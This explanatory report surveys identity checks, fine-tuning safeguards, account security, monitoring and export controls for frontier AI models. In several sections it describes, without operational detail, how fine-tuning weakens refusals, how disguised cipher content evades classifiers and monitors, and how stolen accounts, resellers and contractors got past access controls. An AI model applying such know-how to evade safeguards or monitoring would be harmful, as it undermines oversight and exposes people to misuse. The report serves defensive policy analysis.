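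The researchers also found that customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. This may be because ordinary training data contains almost no refusals. In every letter in the insurer's file, the writer does what someone asked, so the model may learn to comply more generally.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one type of attack made nearly all the tested models comply with harmful requests, even though only a very small part of the training data was harmful. A model that complies may still do the task badly, so the danger depends on how capable the model was before the attack.

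Screening each prompt isn't enough, because fine-tuning can undermine the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals. Researchers have trained models to exchange harmful content in a disguised form that a classifier doesn't recognize. According to the survey, this method takes a lot of computation, limits what the model can express, and may become easy to spot as providers improve their defenses.

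### Where a provider can step in

Before training starts, a provider can verify the customer with the same ID or business check it uses for other products. This check doesn't prevent accidents, because a legitimate customer, such as an insurer, could pass it and still unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

Verification helps against a customer who never plans to use the tuned model. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the numbers a service reports during training can help attackers refine prompt injections, hidden instructions that hijack products built on a model. Testing the finished model wouldn't reveal this misuse, so the provider would have to report less during training or know who was receiving the numbers.

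Providers can next screen the training data. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automated screening that begins when a customer starts a training job. As of March 2025, Microsoft stopped a job if it found harmful content above a set severity, told the customer which categories had failed, and didn't charge for the job.

Screening can miss a harmful dataset. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran datasets designed to make models harmful through the moderation filter that OpenAI offers to developers. The filter flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, it missed all the harmful examples, which made up 1% of the data, and flagged only others, such as a passage musing about death.

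The same experiment shows why a provider can't just reject every file with a flagged example. The filter flagged 10.75% of an existing public dataset that the researchers adapted for two of their attacks. At that rate, an ordinary file of 1,000 examples would contain about 108 flagged ones. OpenAI may screen training data with something better than its public filter, so these figures don't give the error rate of its fine-tuning service.

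A provider can also mix examples of safe behavior into the customer's training data, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) mentions. This is one of the few measures that could help the insurer, whose data contains nothing harmful to find. However, too many added examples could make the model worse at the job the customer is paying for.

After training, the provider can test the tuned model. As of June 2026, OpenAI assessed each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit advice, and blocked the model if too many answers in any category failed. It told customers which categories had failed so that they could fix their data, but dishonest customers received this information too.

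None of the 13 categories specifically covers breaking into computers or developing biological weapons, the two areas where OpenAI restricts access most. The "illicit" category is broad and may cover both, but a model could pass while being much more likely than the original to help with exploits. Tests also detect only the behavior they check for, and a model trained to accept disguised requests can still refuse plain ones.

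If the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can limit who may use it. A model with weakened safeguards is less worrying if only an insurer's claims staff can use it than if the insurer puts it in a public chatbot. Limiting access doesn't protect against a customer who intends to misuse the model.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced on November 11 that developers can attach an anonymized label for each user to their Gemini requests. For products with many users, this lets Google trace a violation to one person instead of penalizing the whole project. The tracing works only if developers label requests honestly.

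The last stage is to monitor use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which an unmodified model reads the requests and answers, from untrusted monitoring, in which the tuned model reads them itself. An unmodified model may be unable to decode disguised content; the tuned model may be able to, but it was trained by the customer being monitored.

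### What became of OpenAI's check

OpenAI's identity check applied to reinforcement fine-tuning. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies correct answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a program that scores the model's attempts. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI suggested this method for difficult specialist work such as medical diagnosis. It can make a model succeed more often at a task it occasionally gets right, but it can't teach the model a task it always fails. A provider therefore needs to know what the grader rewards as well as what is in the data.

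In May 2025, OpenAI let verified organizations use reinforcement fine-tuning on its reasoning model o4-mini, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. On the same day, OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning of the smaller GPT-4.1 nano to every paying API customer.

If the aim was to stop customers from weakening models' refusals, the check was oddly placed, because the 2023 researchers had done so by training on example answers, which customers could still do without verification. OpenAI already required many customers to verify before using o4-mini at all, so the rule may have had more to do with the model than with the training.

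The check also wasn't much of an obstacle for at least one user. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post written about a month after the launch, describes uploading pictures of an ID and a face and getting approval immediately. The post recommends the service to AI safety researchers and calls it accessible to anyone, which is fair, since the check established who customers were but didn't vet their purpose.

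The check disappeared along with the product. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23. OpenAI was closing the rest of the service in stages, according to the timeline that OpenAI still had in place in mid-November:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From July 2, organizations needed to have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days to train another.
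- From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job.

An established customer can therefore still fine-tune a model in December 2026, but a new customer can't, even with valid identity documents. OpenAI's October verification rules don't mention fine-tuning.

The remaining models are also old. In June, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on January 5 will have nine days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

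OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the closure. Sawers (2026), writing on a software company's blog, attributed it to newer models reducing the need for fine-tuning. This is plausible, since a customer can now get a model to write in a house style by describing that style in the prompt. Closing the service removes the risk of misuse more completely than an ID check could, but it also takes the tool away from honest customers.

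### What other services require

Microsoft still allows more fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed the method as generally available for o4-mini and available by invitation only for GPT-5. Customers who wanted to fine-tune GPT-5 had to contact their Microsoft account team. Microsoft (2026) had announced the restricted GPT-5 release in May.

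Microsoft's guide describes no identity procedure or standard for approval, so an applicant can't tell whether Microsoft is assessing risk or simply choosing its larger customers. An account team probably knows which company it is dealing with and may turn away a suspicious one, but an invitation isn't the same as a know-your-customer check.

Microsoft also favors existing customers on older models. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company would let current customers continue training these two models. Hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions, according to the post.

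Google is moving in the opposite direction from OpenAI. On November 20, 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available and did not announce any special approval requirement for customers. Three days later, it released Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a model for defensive security work, only to customers approved through its Fairwind Program. Google evidently considers a model with fewer security restrictions riskier than a general one that customers can retrain. That is reasonable if Google's screening and testing work well, especially since Gemini 3.8 Flash is less advanced than the Gemini 4 models.

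Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has offered reinforcement fine-tuning of Amazon's own Nova models since December 2025, according to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. In February 2026 it extended this to two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require customers who use Claude there to cooperate when Anthropic makes reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This requirement covers any use of Claude and is not specific to fine-tuning.

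Several cloud providers fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and Microsoft has offered a larger Llama model, Qwen3 32B and others. Customers could download these models and train them themselves, so an identity check in the cloud protects less. The check still has some value because large models need expensive hardware that many people can't get any other way.

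Cloud services can make large models easier to fine-tune. InfoQ (2025) reported that Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, could fine-tune models as large as Qwen-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, and that customers could switch models by changing one line of code. Tinker trains a small set of additional parameters, which reduces the memory needed and makes fine-tuning practical for teams with limited resources. Early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

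The account rules in Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate information and keep it up to date, but not to provide an identity document. The company may monitor how customers use the service and what they upload, but doesn't have to, and it can suspend an account immediately for a security risk or suspected fraud. It may also let customers download the weights of open models they have tuned, so any check has to happen before the download.

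### Proposals to make customer checks a legal duty

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule on identity checks. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their customers' identities. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, traced the proposal to two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 concerned verifying foreign cloud customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 extended the duty to foreign resellers and added reporting on AI.

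Cloud providers would have had to run a Customer Identification Program for foreign customers and report on it to the department. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. A foreign customer renting chips to fine-tune an open-weight model would have needed to show identification, but the provider would probably not have had to report a small fine-tuning job. Neither requirement would have applied to American customers.

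The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed with the goal but opposed the method. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that customers would have to hand over sensitive documents, such as ID scans, in an insecure form. ITIF also doubted that the information would help against attacks and expected American providers to become less competitive.

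The privacy objection is strong, given that Discord users' IDs were exposed in a breach the following year. The second objection is only partly right, because a name helps a provider keep out someone it has already caught, even though it doesn't reveal an attack in progress. The concern about competitiveness depends on whether other countries adopt similar rules, since customers who don't want to show ID can rent chips abroad.

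The proposal had not become a binding rule by the spring of 2026. The public comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the responses. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, also recorded the proposal as not enacted.

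The department took a narrower step in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on the remote use of advanced American chips, which Egan and Heim had identified as a gap three years earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to provide these chips if they know that a data center will use them to sell significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule took effect on November 19.

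A rule now gives data centers a reason to find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer. But it concerns large amounts of computing power and the customer's home country, so it doesn't cover a fraudster in Ohio or Paris who rents a few chips to fine-tune an open-weight model.

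## Keeping approved access in approved hands

An AI company vets a person or an organization but grants access to an account, so anyone who controls the account gets the same help. A thief can take over the account, an approved user can lend or sell it, and a business can build its access into a product that strangers use.

Criminals already trade in stolen AI accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for usage they hadn't authorized. Another organization had a bill of nearly $1 million by the time it contained the fraud. Many buyers probably just want cheap access, but an approved security account would be worth more to an attacker because its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in the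 months before September 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers.

### Protecting the login

OpenAI tightened its login rules for individual members in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security*, published on April 30, announced a setting that replaces passwords with stronger methods. Individuals using the most permissive security models had to turn it on from June 1. In August OpenAI said that all individual Daybreak members would also need a hardware security key from September 1. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* repeated that date, but OpenAI's help page gave existing members until October 1.

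A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. It holds a secret that never leaves the device and works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the Daybreak requirement. When a member registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device to confirm which model of key it is.

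A thief who can't log in may try to reset the account instead, so the setting turns off email recovery and text-message login codes, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. Members get recovery keys to store somewhere safe, and using one starts a 48-hour wait. Someone who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

Hardware keys don't protect a session that is already open. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that malware has copied logged-in Claude sessions from victims' devices, letting attackers use the accounts without a password. OpenAI's setting shortens sessions, so a stolen one expires sooner. Login rules don't help when a member willingly hands over the key or enters requests for somebody else.

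The stricter rules have also caused problems for honest users. Advanced Account Security isn't available for employer-managed accounts. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member approved in April says their work address didn't qualify. OpenAI's support team suggested opening a personal account. The member did so and passed the Persona check, but OpenAI then refused access.

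Organizations follow separate rules. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires single sign-on wherever staff use Daybreak Red. With single sign-on, the employer controls one login for many services, so it can end a departing employee's access to all of them at once.

### Credentials that expire

Software can't tap a hardware key, so it usually sends an API key, which is a long password, with each request. Developers sometimes publish these keys by accident, and a thief can use a copied key until somebody cancels it.

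Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that week will work for another three and a half days on average. That is still long enough to attack a company, but a key forgotten in an old file soon becomes useless.

On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access. It will also require a login method that resists phishing, rather than accepting any second login step. Anthropic recommends that members switch to Workload Identity Federation. With this method, a program proves which approved system it is running on and receives a temporary credential. This leaves no permanent key to steal, although an intruder who controls the approved system can still use it to get new credentials.

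Anthropic's instructions on API keys for the two higher tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must confirm that they replace their keys every seven days, but the Claude Console setup steps require API keys to be turned off for these tiers. Applicants should plan to work without API keys, since that is the stricter rule.

The higher tiers also require company email addresses, devices the organization controls, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and protection against malware, which helps against session theft. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. For example, a Console workspace stays inactive until its settings comply. For other rules, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organization's word.

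### Limiting who can use the access, and from where

A company with 5,000 employees may have 20 who need a less restricted model. If all 5,000 get it, a thief has 250 times as many accounts to target. Both programs therefore let administrators turn on access for only part of an organization. Anthropic uses separate workspaces or staff roles, while OpenAI uses roles and separate API projects. Neither allows approved access in the default workspace or project, where unrelated traffic is most likely to end up.

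Anthropic's cheaper Team plan is an exception because approval covers every user. A 30-person company that wants to limit Defense Access to two security staff needs a Console or Enterprise account instead. Anthropic's higher tiers cap users at 75 and 25, which serves the same purpose as separate workspaces and makes it easier for a reviewer to know what each person normally does.

Network restrictions make a stolen credential harder to use elsewhere. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. A stolen key won't work from any other address, though a thief who has broken into the customer's network can still use it there. Anthropic's higher tiers require controls on outbound traffic, which limit what the customer's machines can reach. These controls are more useful for containing an AI agent that strays from its task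 or stopping an insider from sending results outside the network.

### Resale and products for strangers

If a security firm with approved access puts the model behind a chat box on its website, every visitor gets help that the AI company meant only for the firm's staff, and the AI company doesn't know who the visitors are. To prevent this, OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it or embed it in a product. Anthropic's narrower restrictions on client work serve the same purpose.

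A business that secretly resells access is harder to stop, as Anthropic found before it had its current tiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used to collect training data with those of ordinary customers.

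The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it, so bans worked poorly as long as new accounts were easy to open.

The case shows that people exploit special routes into a service. Anthropic said that fraudsters most often used its routes for students, security researchers and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. The people involved were not approved users of a trusted-access program, so the case doesn't show how often approved users resell access.

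### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

Anthropic could compare those accounts only because it had records of what they sent. But many businesses want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company deletes each request and answer after processing it. A bank or law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will keep their information.

But a single request often reveals little. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender could ask either question, but the two conversations together may look like preparation for an attack. A system that doesn't retain the first conversation can't connect it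 to the second.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended zero retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, and requires conversations to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. By November 9, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed three generations of Fable and Mythos under the rule. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule and wrote in an August risk report that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios.

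OpenAI took a different approach. On August 19, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't read the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI. By late November, OpenAI generally required this system for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero retention.

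In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which likewise leaves the data and any human review with the customer. The system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, some businesses may use Fable with zero retention for internal work.

Both systems work well for stolen accounts, since the customer wants to find the thief and knows what its staff normally do. They work less well when the customer itself is misusing its access, because a dishonest firm won't investigate itself and OpenAI's limited alert may not be enough to establish misuse. An approved penetration tester develops attacks every day, so the label "offensive cyber activity" would apply to both a legitimate test and a crime. OpenAI would have to act on incomplete evidence or ask the suspected customer for more.

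Anthropic's security program normally requires that people be able to review automated alerts, but Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review. For now, only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program on Bedrock, so customers who would accept the ordinary monitoring have to wait.

### Access that bypassed the program

Controls on customers don't protect a model that someone can reach another way. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes an April 2026 Bloomberg report that a few members of a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and it reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems and,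 according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access went any further.

Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same incident in more detail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

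The fast response came only after slow detection. A company that gives outside workers access to a restricted model should give them the same expiring credentials and user limits as its customers. Even with perfect controls on vendors, many people would still have legitimate access. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had selected probably had access, and that he thought a leak was bound to happen.

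### Taking access away

Revoking access limits the damage after other controls fail. OpenAI's terms for organizations require customers to report suspected unauthorized use immediately and allow OpenAI to suspend access without a refund. Individual Daybreak members can lose approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their only qualifying hardware key. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but they have to verify their identity again to regain approval and may be refused.

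Revocation can remove access from the wrong people. On August 19, individual users began reporting in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again, but some couldn't. One user, who had held access for more than a month, followed OpenAI's instructions and was then found ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original fault but said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Another user reported being rejected three times, after which the site allowed no more attempts.

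This was the verification error OpenAI apologized for. OpenAI removed access when it corrected the error, so it may have approved people without a proper check. That would justify removing access quickly, but OpenAI doesn't explain what went wrong or how many people it affected. A company in this position could give account owners a few days to verify again before they lose access, unless their accounts show signs of misuse. It should also test the new verification process before sending everyone through it.

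### Signs of misuse

The clearest warning is use that doesn't match the approved purpose, such as a team approved for malware analysis that starts asking how to break into a particular bank. These signs are also worth tracking:

| Sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Login or API request from an unfamiliar network | Stolen account | Travel or a new cloud provider |
| Sudden jump in use or cost | Theft or resale | Response to a break-in |
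| Many accounts with the same payment details and timing | Resale or fraudulent accounts | One company's automated work |
| Thousands of slight variations on one request | Copying the model or testing its safeguards | Ordinary software testing |
| More active users than the approved team has members | Sharing | New staff whom nobody has registered |

An operator should also measure how long misuse lasts before anyone notices it, separately from how long it takes to end the access. In the contractors' case, reporting only the 90-minute response would have hidden the weeks of exposure before it.

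Outsiders can't make these measurements because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of approved users who misuse their access or the share whose access it withdraws. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarizes cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But Anthropic's security program covered only Opus and Sonnet models at the time, so the absence of Mythos cases is weak evidence about how its members behaved. The cases also evidently leave out some kinds of improper access, since the contractors used Mythos Preview without authorization during those months.

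Anthropic does publish counts for other kinds of abuse. Its Transparency Hub lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material that it identified by matching known files in the first half of 2026. It could also publish the number of approved security users and the number whose access was withdrawn, without exposing any customer. Those figures would still need an outside check, because ten withdrawals among 5,000 users could mean that nearly everyone is honest or that the monitoring misses most of the misuse.

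## How far the programs have grown and whom they leave out

In April 2025 OpenAI had only one identity check, for customers who wanted to use its newest models through the API. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran trusted-access programs for both security and biology, and Google ran one for security. The growth was uneven. The companies opened some previously restricted abilities to everyone, and in June 2026 the US government took over deciding who could use two of Anthropic's models.

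### From one check to several programs

| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI requires organizations to verify before using certain new models | Added |
| May 2025 | OpenAI limits reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organizations | Added |
| February 2026 | OpenAI launches its security program as a pilot | Added |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing members and starts asking some Claude users for ID; OpenAI adds tiers and launches GPT-Rosalind | Added and widened |
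| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public; the US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifts the restrictions | Opened, tightened, reopened |
| August 2026 | OpenAI creates Daybreak Blue and Red; Anthropic enrolls its first biology participants | Widened |
| September 2026 | Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws; OpenAI opens GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide | Opened and widened |
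| October 2026 | Anthropic adds Mythos and three tiers to its security program; OpenAI retires o4-mini, and the fine-tuning check goes with it | Widened and dropped |
| November 2026 | OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and no longer accepts individuals' applications for Red; Google limits a security model to approved customers | Added and tightened |
| December 15, 2026 | Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access | Tightened |

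Most of this growth happened within ten months. In the February pilot, individuals could pass an automated ID check to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organizations could use more permissive models, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI added more tiers in April, and on May 7 it began offering another specialized model, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

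Approved users also gained permission to do more. In February, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed creating malware and copying data out of networks among the activities the program still aimed to prevent. By August, OpenAI's Red model would write a tool to bypass a Mac's password prompts, though such a tool isn't necessarily malware.

The programs cover more models too. Anthropic's security program applied to four Opus and Sonnet models until October 6, when Anthropic added Mythos. OpenAI's Red tier reduced refusals on 11 models by the end of November. But most Blue users get the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest models.

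Meanwhile, the requirements became stricter. OpenAI originally required an ID and a face scan. An individual in Daybreak now also needs a hardware security key, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that applicants must be willing to share extended personal information. Members of Anthropic's program normally have to let the company keep their data. A researcher who wanted the least restricted help therefore had to give up more privacy in late 2026 than in early 2025, but got much more in return.

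### How many users have access

The companies have published few participant counts, and they don't all count the same thing:

| Program | Date | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | About 50 participants |
| Project Glasswing | June 2, 2026 | 150 more organizations |
| Mythos 5, after the US government's partial approval | June 26, 2026 | More than 100 US institutions |
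| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | April 14, 2026 | Scaling up to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | September 3, 2026 | "Thousands of defenders" in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | August and October 2026 | No number in the announcement or program rules |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | September 2026 | "First participants", with no number |

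The Glasswing figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The two groups total about 200 organizations, but the number of people with access could be much higher, since one large company can have hundreds of security staff.

The largest count, in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), includes both organizations and workspaces, which are separate areas that a company can set up within OpenAI's products. If some companies have several workspaces, fewer than 2,000 companies have joined. The count excludes OpenAI's biology programs.

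OpenAI's program probably grew a lot between April and September, but the published figures don't show by how much. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to "hundreds of teams", which described a direction, not a current count. In September, it reported 2,000 organizations and workspaces, which are different units from teams. Growth among individuals is even harder to estimate because both announcements give only "thousands", which could mean 3,000 or 30,000.

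Anthropic blames high demand for delays in its Red Team reviews, which suggests that its security program is attracting many applicants, though the delays could also mean that Anthropic has few reviewers. Some members announce their admission. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, promotes what the security company calls the first public map of how the industry uses the program. But companies have a commercial reason to advertise approval but not rejection, so a list built from such announcements would miss the applicants Anthropic turned down.

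The announcements also omit the number of applicants. Daybreak's 2,000 approvals would suggest an easy check if 2,500 organizations had applied, but if 20,000 had applied, OpenAI would have turned most of them away or kept them waiting.

### Abilities that no longer require a check

Developers have kept these programs but lifted many of the restrictions on particular abilities. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stricter safeguards. On September 1 it stopped blocking people from using Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group in late June, but by August 11 Poireault was describing what "general users" could do with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unverified customers could use GPT-5 through the API as early as 2025, though they couldn't stream its answers.

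Developers seem to require identity checks mainly for the newest and most dangerous capabilities, and to remove them once safeguards improve or similar help becomes common. An applicant who is refused today may therefore get the same capability without a check a few months later, but that is too late for someone dealing with a security breach this week.

Anthropic also offers a restricted model's help without vetting each user. In August, it let Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't give Mythos their own instructions, such as asking it to write an exploit. This suits a company that wants to fix its own software, but a penetration tester would get much less from it because testers need to direct the model.

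Some developers never add an identity check, and the developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 couldn't apply one to every user. In tests Anthropic ran after the government's action against Fable 5, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. So did every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An identity check on Fable would therefore not have kept that particular help from anyone, but the task was easy, so the result doesn't show that Kimi matches Fable at harder ones.

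Anthropic didn't require ID from everyone who used Fable 5 either. So most users of the strongest public models have never gone through a trusted-access program, and the programs' growth mainly affects a professional minority.

### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's security safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were Americans, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI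 models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department cited two legal powers in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

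Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered this use of both powers unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department didn't yet have that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for foreigners from any country. But Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

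The order could apply inside the United States because a rule on "deemed exports" treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, by this logic, an export can happen when both the user and the model are in the country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

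Access returned in stages. On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US companies and government agencies. The department's letter didn't mention Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the controls stayed in force for every organization the government hadn't explicitly approved. The department lifted them on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos initially returned only to the approved US organizations, so Glasswing's foreign members waited longer. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

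The June 26 letter also allowed foreign employees of the approved organizations to use Mythos. A French engineer at an approved American bank could have access, but an equally skilled French engineer at an unapproved startup could not. Two weeks earlier, the government had excluded both because of their nationality. It now trusted the bank to supervise its staff, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they approve an organization.

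### When a government decides whom to trust

A government can know things about an applicant that an AI company doesn't, such as whether a foreign intelligence service controls it. Semafor reported that US officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. A passport check on the person who submitted the application would probably not have revealed those links.

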